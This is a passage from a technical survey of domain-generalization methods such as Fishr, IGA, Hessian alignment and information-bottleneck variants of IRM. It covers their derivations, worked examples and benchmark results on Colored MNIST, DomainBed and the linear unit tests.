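The AND-mask and Fish did best on synthetic tasks where $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every environment, including the test environment. The spiral determines the label in the spirals task, and the shape determines it in CdSprites-N. In the training data, a rule based on the shortcuts also predicts the label perfectly. Each shortcut occurs in only one environment, so the weights that detect it receive a consistent gradient from that environment only, while the weights for the spiral or shape receive one from all of them. In the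 two-bit example, one colour feature predicts the label in all the training environments to differing degrees, so gradient agreement is a much weaker signal.

Koyama and Yamaguchi allow concept shift, as long as some feature of the input has the same relation to the label in every environment. They prove that the predictor based on this feature is optimal in the worst case if every possible environment has a counterpart in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. For an environment of animals photographed in their natural habitats, the counterpart could show the same animals in the same light in front of a studio screen. If the possible environments include only animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps predict the label and the guarantee does not apply.

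IGA can correct some concept shifts but not others, depending on what varies between environments. In the earlier regression, the predictor gives weight $a$ to the cause and weight $b$ to the effect. If only the noise in the effect differs between environments, the gradients differ in proportion to $b$. A large variance penalty then forces $b=0$, and the lowest risk is at the causal predictor, $a=1$. If only the noise in the label differs, the gradients match when $b=1$, and the lowest-risk model with $b=1$ ignores the cause. Equalizing the risks gives the same answer in both cases, so comparing gradients instead of risks does not solve the problem of unequal label noise.

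The look-ahead step makes the first case worse. At the causal predictor, the gradient for $b$ is $-2\sigma_Y^2$ in every environment, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but the step still moves $b$ away from 0. With $\sigma_Y^2=2$ and $\eta=0.1$, $b$ rises from 0 to 0.4. The step corrects the weights in the two-bit example, so a user who does not know how the environments differ cannot tell whether to include it.

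## Matching the variance of per-example gradients: Fishr

AND-mask, IGA and Fish all use one average gradient per environment. Suppose four examples in one environment each have a gradient of 1 for some weight, and four examples in another have gradients of 5, −3, 5 and −3. Both averages are 1, so these methods can't distinguish the two environments by this weight, even though the second environment's gradients differ in sign from example to example. Fishr detects the difference because it compares the variance of per-example gradients across environments.

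For example $i$ in environment $e$, let $g_{e,i}$ be the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the weights, and let $G_e$ be the average over the $n_e$ examples. The variance vector has one entry per weight:

$$v_e=\frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(g_{e,i}-G_e\big)^2,$$

where the square applies to each component separately. With $\bar v$ for the average of these vectors over the environments, Ramé and colleagues add the penalty

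$$\Omega_{\text{Fishr}}(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\|v_e-\bar v\|^2$$

to the mean training risk, with weight $\lambda$.

### Training procedure and cost

Storing each example's gradient for every weight of a large image network takes more memory than a GPU has. Ramé and colleagues therefore compute the variances only for the final linear classifier. In a two-class logistic classifier, an example's gradient for the weight on feature $z_k$ is $(p-y)z_k$, where $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $p$ is the predicted probability that $y=1$. Both $p$ and $z_k$ depend on the earlier layers, so the penalty still changes the whole network.

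```
repeat for each training step:
    for each environment e = 1, ..., m:
        draw a batch from environment e
        risk[e] = average loss over the batch
        g[i]    = gradient of example i's loss for the classifier weights
        var[e]  = variance of g[i] over the batch, weight by weight
        avg[e]  = gamma * (old avg[e], held constant) + (1 - gamma) * var[e]
    objective = average of risk[1], ..., risk[m]
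    if the warm-up is over:
        mean_avg  = average of avg[1], ..., avg[m]
        penalty   = average over e of |(avg[e] - mean_avg) / (1 - gamma)|^2
        objective = objective + lambda * penalty
    take one gradient step on objective, for the whole network
```

The warm-up is a period of plain ERM in which the network learns some useful features. The moving average steadies the variance estimates, which are noisy in small batches. At the default $\gamma=0.95$, it reduces the sampling noise about as much as a batch 39 times larger would, if the weights barely change in the meantime. For a gap that persists from batch to batch, dividing by $1-\gamma$ makes the penalty's gradient $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as strong as without averaging, or 20 times at the default, although the division was supposed to make the penalty's strength independent of $\gamma$. Anyone who changes $\gamma$ should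 therefore adjust $\lambda$ too.

The moving average matters most when the difference between environments is subtle. Ramé and colleagues tested it on the Colored MNIST task in DomainBed, a benchmark that gives every method the same datasets and search budget. When they held out the environment where the link between colour and label is reversed and chose hyperparameters using test data, the average raised Fishr's accuracy from 34.0% to 58.9% and V-REx's from 55.2% to 59.9%. On OfficeHome, where the environments look very different, it raised Fishr's accuracy only from 67.5% to 68.2%.

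Restricting the penalty to the classifier may also help accuracy. Ramé and colleagues could not run Fishr on all the weights of a large network, but they could run IGA both ways. On OfficeHome, IGA reached 56.9% with gradients for all weights and 67.2% with gradients for the classifier alone, compared with 66.4% for ERM. They suggest the early layers need to be free to adapt to differences in the pixels.

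Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr takes only slightly more time and memory than ERM. On PACS, where the classifier has 14,343 weights, it took 2.7% more time and 0.2% more memory. On DomainNet, where the classifier has 706,905 weights for 345 classes, it took 6.5% more time and 7.0% more memory.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, measured a much higher overhead. With a small vision transformer on PACS, a training step took 0.68 seconds for Fishr and 0.36 for ERM, and memory use doubled from 6.9 to 14.1 GB. They caution that times depend on how busy the hardware was, and the original measurements used a different network, ResNet-50. CORAL, an older method that matches feature covariances and needs no per-example gradients, also took 45% longer than ERM in their tests but used no extra memory. Timing Fishr on the intended network is therefore safer than assuming that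 it adds little overhead.

### From the inconsistency score to gradient variance

The theoretical case for Fishr starts from the inconsistency score, which is high when weights that are equally good in one environment differ in another. Ramé and colleagues assume that the trained weights $\theta^*$ are a local minimum in every environment at once, and that each risk is a quadratic bowl around them. Write $H_e$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R_e$, which describes how steeply the bowl curves. For small $\epsilon$, the score is then

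$$\mathcal I^\epsilon(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\Big[\underbrace{R_B(\theta^*)-R_A(\theta^*)}_{\text{risk gap}}+\underbrace{\max_{\frac12\Delta^\top H_A\Delta\le\epsilon}\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_B\Delta}_{\text{curvature term}}\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is a small change in the weights. Parascandolo and colleagues had assumed that both risks were zero, so the risk gap did not appear in their analysis.

Suppose a model with one weight has risks of 0.2 and 0.3 in two environments, with curvatures of 0.05 and 1. The risk gap is 0.1. A change in the weight that raises the first environment's risk by $\epsilon=0.01$ raises the second's by 0.2, so the score is $0.1+0.2=0.3$. If the two environments had equal risks and equal curvatures, the score would be 0.01.

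Computing Hessians during training is expensive, so Ramé and colleagues replace them with gradient variances in four steps:

1. The Hessian of the log loss is close to the Fisher information matrix. This is the average product of an example's gradient with itself, for labels drawn at random from the model's own predicted probabilities.
2. The actual labels replace the random ones, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. It needs one gradient per example instead of one per class.
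3. Where the mean gradient is zero, the empirical Fisher matrix equals the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, up to scale.
4. The diagonal of the covariance matrix, which is the vector $v_e$, replaces the whole matrix.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is "not fully justified theoretically", because it requires the predicted probabilities to match the true label rates. For example, a logistic classifier might predict 0.9 on examples whose label is 1 only 75% of the time. The curvature for the bias, the constant added to the classifier's output, is then $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The average squared gradient is $0.75\times0.1^2+0.25\times0.9^2=0.21$, more than twice as large.

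The fourth step relies on the observation that late in training most of a Hessian's weight lies on its diagonal. Using only the diagonal also seems to do little harm in practice. On Colored MNIST, matching the full covariance matrix of the classifier's gradients gave 69.1% test accuracy, while matching only its diagonal gave 69.5%.

The assumption of a common minimum is harder to defend. In the two-bit example, colour predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other, so the ERM solution is not a minimum in either. Ramé and colleagues separately argue that, before convergence, the network is less likely to learn one environment's shortcut faster than another's if the gradients have similar statistics in all environments.

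Their measurements support part of the argument. In a network trained by ERM on Colored MNIST, the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian had a cosine similarity above 0.9999 for the classifier's weights and about 0.996 for all weights. But cosine similarity ignores scale, and the comparison treats each environment separately, so it does not show that differences in gradient variance between environments track differences in curvature.

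In the two-bit example, the average squared gradients differ from the diagonal of the Hessian. Suppose a logistic classifier uses only colour and predicts the label that colour indicates with probability 0.85, the average rate in training. Its diagonal curvature is $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$ for the bias and for both weights, in both environments. Its average squared gradient is 0.0925 at $\beta_e=0.1$ and 0.1625 at $\beta_e=0.2$. Matching the diagonals of the Hessians would therefore not penalize this classifier, but matching the squared gradients does. Fishr detects the use of colour here because the classifier's errors differ between the environments.

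### How much of Fishr is V-REx

The gradient with respect to the bias is $p-y$, so its average square in environment $e$ is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities there. Matching this quantity across environments is V-REx with squared error in place of log loss. Fishr is nearly the same, but it also subtracts the squared mean gradient, which is zero at a common minimum.

For the weight on feature $z_k$, the average squared gradient is the average of $(p-y)^2z_k^2$, which is the squared error weighted towards examples in which the feature is large. Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr as a feature-adaptive version of V-REx. If the feature is either 0 or 1, the quantity is the share of examples with the feature times the squared error among them. Under covariate shift, this share can differ between environments. Suppose that 20% of the images at one hospital and 40% at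 another show a certain feature, and that the squared error is 0.1 for every kind of image at both. V-REx with squared error then has zero penalty, but Fishr penalizes the difference between 0.02 and 0.04. Fishr can therefore move a model away from $P(Y\mid X)$ even when the risks are equal, whereas the IRM and IGA penalties are zero at $P(Y\mid X)$.

In the linear two-bit model with squared error, the Fishr penalty computed without subtracting the mean gradient is exactly 32 times the V-REx penalty, the variance of the risks. The gradient for either weight is twice the prediction error times a bit, and the square of a bit is 1, so the average squared gradient for each weight is $4R_e$. Subtracting the mean gradient changes the result, because even the best shape predictor has a nonzero mean gradient for the unused colour weight.

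| Version | λ | Shape weight | Colour weight | Squared error at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient kept | 10 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Mean gradient kept | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Mean gradient subtracted | 10 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Mean gradient subtracted | 100 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 1.54 |
| Best predictor from shape alone | | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

Both versions learn to follow shape, but the standard one becomes overconfident as $\lambda$ grows, like IGA without its look-ahead step. A neural network can avoid this by removing colour from its features, so that the classifier has no colour weight. This may be why both versions scored 69.5% on Colored MNIST when Ramé and colleagues applied them to the classifier only.

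Fishr also has the same problem as V-REx with unequal noise. In the earlier regression with one cause and one effect, V-REx prefers the predictor that copies the effect when only the label noise differs between environments. Fishr does too. With label-noise variances of 1 and 3, all other variances equal to 1 and normally distributed noise, its penalty is 16 for that predictor and 1,616 for the causal one. The gap is so large because the squared gradient contains the squared error times the squared input, and for the causal predictor the label noise enters both.

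Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which these failures do not arise. They assume that hidden core factors determine the label in the same way everywhere. They prove that if these factors also have the same distribution in every environment, a model that depends only on them has equal risks across environments. Its mean gradients are also equal if small changes to the weights do not make it depend on anything else. The condition fails when one hospital sees more ambiguous cases than another. Even when it holds, a model with equal risks and mean gradients may still depend on other factors.

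### Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues reused the network and all the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned for IRM, and replaced only the penalty. The penalty's weight jumps to about 91,000 at epoch 190 of 501. Each environment's batch contains all 25,000 of its images, so they didn't need a moving average. The last column gives accuracy on test digits without colour. All figures are averages over ten runs.

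| Method | Training | Test | Test, grey digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.0% | 71.0% |
| IRM | 71.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.7% | 67.2% | 68.6% |
| Fishr, gradients for all weights | 69.6% | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, classifier only | 71.0% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Fishr, feature extractor only | 65.6% | 73.8% | 70.0% |

The settings were chosen for IRM, so tuning gives Fishr no advantage in the comparison. The results still depend on test data, because the original search for those settings used it.

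The highest test accuracy, from the version with gradients for the feature extractor, is misleading. A network that uses only shape should do equally well in training and at test, or slightly worse at test if it has memorized some images. This version did 8 points better at test, which suggests that it partly predicts the opposite of what colour indicates. On grey digits it was no better than the other versions of Fishr. The version with gradients for all weights shows a small gap in the same direction, and the classifier-only version shows none. When Ramé and colleagues kept the mean gradient instead of subtracting it, test accuracy no longer exceeded training accuracy for the feature extractor (71.5% in training, 69.1% at test) or for all weights (71.0% and 70.0%).

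Fishr reduced the differences it was designed to reduce. The squared difference between the two training risks was 0.010 under ERM and 0.0000038 under the version of Fishr that uses gradients for all weights. The squared distance between the diagonals of the two Hessians was 0.29 under ERM and 0.00027 under the same version of Fishr. Both gaps shrank and test accuracy rose once the penalty took effect at epoch 190. The Hessians stayed large under Fishr but were small under ERM, so flatter minima, which researchers often associate with better generalization, do not explain the gain in accuracy.

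These measurements cannot separate the effect of the curvature from that of the risks, since V-REx also learns shape. The overlap is clearer in a variant of the task without the 25% label noise, where V-REx and classifier-only Fishr both reached 95.3% at test and 94.1% on grey digits. At test, ERM reached 91.8% and IRM 82.2%.

Fishr also solved the linear problem with four binary features on which Shi and colleagues had tested Fish, reaching 93% accuracy in both training and testing. It gave a weight of 2.0 to the shared feature and 1.2 to each of the two features specific to one training domain, so it reduced reliance on the domain-specific features but did not eliminate it.

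### Aligning Hessians directly

Later work also aims to match curvature, but without using gradient variance. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that the inconsistency score is a heuristic and that its analysis needs diagonal Hessians. They instead use the transfer measure, which is the largest amount by which a classifier's excess risk in the target environment exceeds its excess risk in the source, over all classifiers that are nearly optimal in the source. Excess risk is the risk minus the lowest achievable risk.

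Suppose both environments have the same best classifier $\theta^*$ for a fixed set of features, and consider another classifier at a distance $\Delta$ from it. The gradients at $\theta^*$ are zero, so the two excess risks differ by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top(H_T-H_S)\Delta$, where $H_S$ and $H_T$ are the source and target Hessians. If all the nearly optimal classifiers lie within a radius $r$ of $\theta^*$, the transfer measure is at most about

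$$\tfrac12 r^2\,\|H_T-H_S\|.$$

The bound no longer needs diagonal Hessians, but it still assumes a common minimum. The target Hessian is also unknown during training, so Hemati and colleagues match the Hessians of the training environments to each other.

They propose two methods, both of which also match the mean gradients. The first, HGP, matches the product of each environment's Hessian and its gradient, which needs only one extra backward pass. This product shrinks as the gradients approach zero late in training. The second, named after Hutchinson's estimator, approximates the diagonal of each environment's Hessian by multiplying the Hessian by 100 random vectors of +1s and −1s.

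On Colored MNIST with the settings tuned for IRM, HGP reached 69.4% test accuracy, about the same as Fishr, and the Hutchinson method reached 74.0%. Hemati and colleagues call 74.0% near-optimal, since shape alone allows 75%. But the Hutchinson method's training accuracy was 61.7%. A network would produce both figures if it used shape in 84% of cases, with 71% accuracy, and predicted the opposite of what colour suggests in the other 16%, so the method probably overcorrects as well.

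They also made the task harder by drawing 95% of each domain's data from one class. Accuracy then fell to 35.5% for Fishr, 35.1% for V-REx, 30.0% for HGP and 14.3% for IRM. The Hutchinson method did best with 47.7%. No method handled the combination of label shift and a colour shortcut well, and Fishr again performed almost the same as V-REx.

An experiment on PACS with sketches held out gives some evidence that matching Hessians helps beyond matching gradients. The Hutchinson method reached 77.0% accuracy when it matched only gradients, 79.4% when it matched only Hessians and 81.4% when it matched both. However, the experiment covers only one test domain, and the results have no reported uncertainty.

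Chen and colleagues extend the bound to several training environments. They assume, as group DRO does, that the target is a mixture of the training environments. They justify this by noting that a mixture of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution, but data from two or three hospitals provide only two or three components. If no classifier is optimal in every environment, their bound has extra terms for the size of the gradients and for how far the shared classifier falls short of each environment's best. This gives a reason to match mean gradients too. Ramé and colleagues found that adding IGA's penalty to Fishr's raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.7% on DomainBed's Colored MNIST, averaged over the held-out environments, and from 68.2% to 68.3% on OfficeHome.

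Their method, closed-form moment alignment (CMA), avoids estimating the Hessian. For one example with features $x$ and predicted class probabilities $p$, the Hessian of the log loss for a linear classifier is

$$H=\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\otimes xx^\top,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The label does not appear in this formula. The labels therefore influence CMA's penalty directly only through the mean gradients, which respond to unequal label noise in the same unhelpful way as the risks. With 65 classes, storing the full matrices took about 75 GB of memory, and a slower version that never forms them took 13.6 GB. On PACS a step took 0.73 seconds in the fast version and 1.17 in the slow one, compared with 7.3 seconds for the Hutchinson method.

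Chen and colleagues also tested Fishr outside its original benchmarks. They froze pretrained networks, transformed their features so that one classifier should be optimal in every environment, and trained only a linear classifier. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6% | 72.2% | 68.8% |
| Fishr | 86.1% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
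| CMA | 86.2% | 74.2% | 69.7% |

Fishr was better than ERM on two datasets and worse on CelebA, where its average accuracy also fell, from 78.8% to 74.0%. Since the features were fixed, the penalty could only change how the classifier weighted them.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned whole vision transformers on five DomainBed datasets and chose the settings using test-domain data. Fishr's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 69.2% for ERM and 71.5% for CMA. Most of Fishr's gain over ERM came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.0%. The gain on the other four datasets averaged 0.7 points.

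## Adding an information bottleneck when invariance alone leaves a choice

IRM, risk extrapolation and the gradient penalties all compare environments, so they cannot distinguish between predictors that use different features but behave identically in every training environment. An information bottleneck chooses among them by favoring the representation that keeps the least information about the input while still predicting the label well enough. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the idea in 1999, according to *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026). In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues added it to ERM and IRM and worked out when it helps.

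### Fully and partially informative invariant features

Invariant features are fully informative if, in every environment, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label once they are known. They are partially informative if the rest of the input still helps predict the label in some environment. In the two-bit example, shape is partially informative. Colour copies the label after noise is added to the label, so colour helps predict it even when shape is known.

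Two versions of Colored MNIST illustrate the two cases. The original, which Ahuja and colleagues call AC-CMNIST, has the 25% label noise and is partially informative. CS-CMNIST has no label noise and ten classes, one per digit, each with its own colour. In the first training environment, every image has its digit's colour. In the second, 90% of the images do and the rest have a random colour. At test time, all colours are random. The drawn digit determines the label, so colour adds no information. In earlier experiments, IRM scored about 50 points higher than ERM on AC-CMNIST but did no better than ERM on CS-CMNIST.

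When the invariant features are fully informative, $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every environment, so the environments differ only by covariate shift and IRM has nothing to remove. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labeled datasets meet this condition, because an annotator labeling a photo of an animal looks at the animal and not at the pasture behind it. An exception is a photo so blurred that the annotator guesses from the background. The condition is less likely to hold when the label is a recorded outcome, such as a patient's readmission, and the inputs include effects of that outcome.

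### A choice that invariance cannot make

Ahuja and colleagues adapt their main example from work by Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur. The invariant bit $X_{\text{inv}}$ and the spurious bit $X_{\text{spu}}$ each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. The label equals $X_{\text{inv}}$, and $X_{\text{spu}}$ copies $X_{\text{inv}}$ with a probability $p_e$ that varies by environment and averages 0.9. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_{\text{inv}}X_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}X_{\text{spu}}$. If $w_{\text{inv}}>|w_{\text{spu}}|$, the prediction always equals the invariant bit, so the training error is zero in every environment. Under 0-1 loss, every such classifier satisfies IRM's constraint and has a V-REx penalty of zero, and adding more environments of the same kind would not change this.

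Log loss separates them, but only weakly. With an invariant weight of 3, a spurious weight of 1, and two environments at $p_e=0.9$ and $0.8$, the risks are 0.029 and 0.040. Tripling both weights shrinks the gap to 0.0002, although the spurious weight is still a third of the invariant one.

The classifiers also agree on all four combinations of the two bits, so they perform equally well in a test environment that changes only the proportions of those combinations. They can differ when the spurious feature takes a new value. For example, if the invariant feature is −1 and the spurious feature is 3, perhaps a green more intense than any in training, the classifier with weights (1, 0.5) outputs $-1 + 0.5 \cdot 3 = +0.5$ and predicts the wrong label.

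The entropy of the output distinguishes the classifiers without new data. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a value. When a representation is a fixed function of the input, its entropy equals the information it carries about the input.

| Weights (invariant, spurious) | Outputs, pooled training data | Training error | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ±1, 50% each | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
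| (1, 0.5) | ±1.5, 45% each; ±0.5, 5% each | 0 | 1.47 bits | 2.05 |
| (1, −0.5) | ±0.5, 45% each; ±1.5, 5% each | 0 | 1.47 bits | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | ±1, 50% each | 10% | 1 bit | 1 |

Any nonzero weight on the spurious bit splits two output values into four and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.47. Among the classifiers with no training error, those that ignore the spurious bit therefore have the lowest entropy. The limit on the error is necessary because the spurious bit alone also has an entropy of 1 bit.

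### IB-ERM and IB-IRM

IB-ERM minimizes the entropy of the representation, summed over the training environments, subject to a mean training risk of at most $r_{\text{th}}$. IB-IRM adds IRM's constraint that a single classifier be optimal in every environment.

The bottleneck alone is not enough when the invariant features are partially informative. In the two-bit example, colour and shape both carry one bit, and colour has the lower training error, so IB-ERM selects colour if $r_{\text{th}}$ is 0.15. Ahuja and colleagues give a case in which compression favours the wrong feature. The label depends, with some noise, on whether two invariant bits differ, and a single spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The invariant representation needs two bits, one more than the spurious one. Only the invariance constraint rules out the spurious bit, because its error rate changes between environments.

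Some problems require both invariance and the bottleneck. Suppose we add a third bit to the two-bit example, for background texture, that copies the shape bit 90% of the time. Invariance excludes colour but allows a predictor that uses both shape and texture, and the bottleneck then excludes texture. Users rarely know which kind of problem they have, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM as the default.

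### What the theory guarantees

The guarantees concern linear models and depend on support, the set of values that a feature can take. Ahuja and colleagues first show that no deterministic algorithm is guaranteed to succeed in linear classification if the invariant features can take new values at test time. Suppose two invariant features take the values (2, 1) and (1, 2) for one class and (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) for the other. The sign of either feature classifies every example correctly, but the two signs disagree at (1, −1), and training data with only these values cannot determine which rule generated the labels. The theorem assumes that the invariant features are bounded in training and lie strictly on either side of the true boundary.

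Linear regression does not have this problem. If the target is a linear function of the same two features, its values at (2, 1) and (1, 2) determine both coefficients, so the fitted function is also correct at (1, −1).

The table shows when each method is guaranteed to reach the best worst-case risk. "Overlap" means that the test values occur somewhere in training, possibly at different frequencies.

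| Task | Invariant features | Overlap, invariant | Overlap, spurious | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full or partial | No | Either | No | No | No | No |
| Classification | Full | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
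| Regression | Full | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partial | Not needed | Not needed | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In the fourth row, the overlap must hold jointly, meaning that every combination of invariant and spurious values at test time also occurs in training. ERM then succeeds even if it uses the spurious features.

The second row is the main result for the bottleneck. It assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus noise, $Z_{\text{spu}}=AZ_{\text{inv}}+W$, where $W$ has mean zero. A classifier's output is then

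$$w_{\text{inv}}\cdot Z_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}\cdot Z_{\text{spu}}=(w_{\text{inv}}+A^\top w_{\text{spu}})\cdot Z_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}\cdot W.$$

If the output is on the correct side of the boundary for every value of $W$, its average over $W$ is too, so dropping the last term does not reduce accuracy. Dropping it also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise to a quantity always raises its entropy. The lowest-entropy solution therefore puts no weight on the spurious features.

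The proof sets $r_{\text{th}}$ equal to the label noise rate, which a user would have to estimate. In classification with partially informative features, the guarantee for IB-IRM requires further assumptions, including that the invariant features are binary and have the same distribution in every environment. In regression, the guarantee for IRM and IB-IRM requires more than twice as many training environments as input dimensions.

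### Variance as a stand-in for entropy

Entropy is hard to minimize by gradient descent. Among all continuous distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, and this entropy rises with the variance. Limiting the variance therefore limits the entropy. The practical objective is

$$\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[R_e+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]+\lambda_{\text{IB}}\operatorname{Var}(\Phi).$$

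Setting $\lambda=0$ gives IB-ERM. Computing the variance over all environments together worked as well as computing it separately in each. On both versions of Colored MNIST, penalizing the last hidden layer, which has 256 units, worked much better than penalizing the output.

Variance and entropy can rank classifiers differently. In the table of weights, (1, −0.5) has a lower variance than (1, 0) but a higher entropy. The variance penalty still finds the right answer in the two-dimensional example, because it acts together with the loss. Write $x=w_{\text{inv}}+w_{\text{spu}}$ for the margin when the two bits agree, $y=w_{\text{inv}}-w_{\text{spu}}$ for the margin when they disagree, and $p$ for the average of $p_e$. With the exponential loss that Ahuja and colleagues analyse, the objective splits into two parts:

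$$p\,\big(e^{-x}+\lambda_{\text{IB}}x^2\big)+(1-p)\,\big(e^{-y}+\lambda_{\text{IB}}y^2\big).$$

Both brackets are the same function, so they have their minimum at the same value. Hence $x=y$ and the spurious weight is zero for any $p$. An ordinary penalty on the squared weights does not make the spurious weight zero. At $p=0.9$ and a penalty weight of 0.58, the variance penalty gives weights of (0.52, 0), and the penalty on squared weights gives (0.44, 0.30).

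ERM would also reach the right classifier here eventually, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues prove that when IB-ERM, at the same $p$ and penalty weight, has reduced the ratio of spurious to invariant weight to 0.001, ERM's ratio is still at least 0.09.

The variance penalty has no such benefit in the original two-bit example. In the linear model with squared error, it multiplies the quadratic part of the loss by $1+\lambda_{\text{IB}}$, which divides both ERM weights by the same factor. At $\lambda_{\text{IB}}=1$, the shape weight falls from 0.29 to 0.15 and the colour weight from 0.60 to 0.30. The prediction still follows colour at any value of $\lambda_{\text{IB}}$.

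When the penalty is applied to a hidden layer, a network could also lower the variance without changing its predictions, by shrinking the layer's features and enlarging the weights applied to them. The CS-CMNIST experiments did not use weight decay to prevent this, but the penalty still helped.

### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) provides six small problems for testing which kinds of spurious feature a method can remove. Each has five invariant and five spurious inputs and, by default, three training environments of 10,000 examples. In the test data, the spurious inputs are shuffled across examples, so a model that relies on them does badly.

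- Example 1 is a regression on causes and effects of the target, with noise that varies between environments.
- Example 2 imitates cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal inputs determine the label but are 100 times smaller than the background inputs, which match the animal in 95% to 99% of cases.
- Example 3 is a classification task in which a small difference between the classes is the same in every environment and a large one varies.

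The other three problems, 1s, 2s and 3s, apply one random rotation to all the inputs, so no single input is invariant.

Aubin and colleagues chose settings on data from the training environments and repeated everything 50 times. None of IRMv1, IGA and AND-mask passed all the tests. On Example 1, IRMv1 and AND-mask had mean squared errors of 11.2 and 10.6, close to the 10.4 of an oracle trained on shuffled data, while IGA did worse than ERM (17.5 compared with 13.4). On Example 2, every method misclassified at least 40% of the test examples in each environment.

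Ahuja and colleagues ran the bottleneck methods under the same protocol. The table gives the mean squared error for Example 1 and the classification error for the others.

| Problem | Training environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
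| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 2s | 6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

IB-ERM solves Example 2, the fully informative case, probably in part because its variance penalty acts on the output and so does not discourage the large weights that the small animal inputs need. IB-IRM solved Example 2 with three environments but not with six. The recommendation to use IB-IRM by default therefore depends on finding a good balance between its two penalties, and tuning two penalty weights is harder than tuning one. The IRM penalty matters more in Example 3, which is partially informative.

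Later papers have reused the tests, sometimes with changes. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) adds variants of Example 3 because the original violates an assumption of the paper's method.

### Image data

The image experiments follow the same division. The COCO images here are photographed objects on coloured backgrounds. Each of the ten classes has a main background colour in training, and the test colours are new.

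| Dataset | Invariant features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | Full | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| AC-CMNIST | Partial | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | Full (assumed) | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO | Full (assumed) | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

On CS-CMNIST, the bottleneck raises accuracy by more than ten points when settings are chosen on data from the training environments. Accuracy is still far below the 99.0% of a network trained on digits whose colour is unrelated to the label. The theory about overlap probably does not explain the gain, because the second training environment contains about 2,000 randomly coloured images and so covers every pair of digit and colour. Faster learning of the invariant feature fits the result better.

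IB-ERM's 50.2% accuracy on AC-CMNIST is chance level for two classes, so a strong penalty had presumably made its outputs almost constant. IB-IRM's accuracy is within the error bars of IRM's, and Ahuja and colleagues chose both settings on test-domain data. With settings chosen on training-domain data, every method scored below 20%.

The other two results are less certain. For Terra Incognita, Ahuja and colleagues held out one camera location and ran three repetitions. The standard deviations were 4.4 points for ERM and 2.1 for IB-ERM. They did not tune the penalty weights on COCO, and IRM's accuracy there varied by about 10 points between runs.

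*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) also reports results in favour of the bottleneck. It compares versions of IRM by calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

### The invariant information bottleneck

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, replace both penalties with estimates of mutual information. Their method, IIB, maximizes

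$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\,I(Y;E\mid Z)-\lambda_{\text{IB}}\,I(X;Z),$$

where $Z$ is the representation and $E$ the environment. The second term is the measure of concept shift that Reddy and colleagues use, with the features in place of the input.

The network has three parts:

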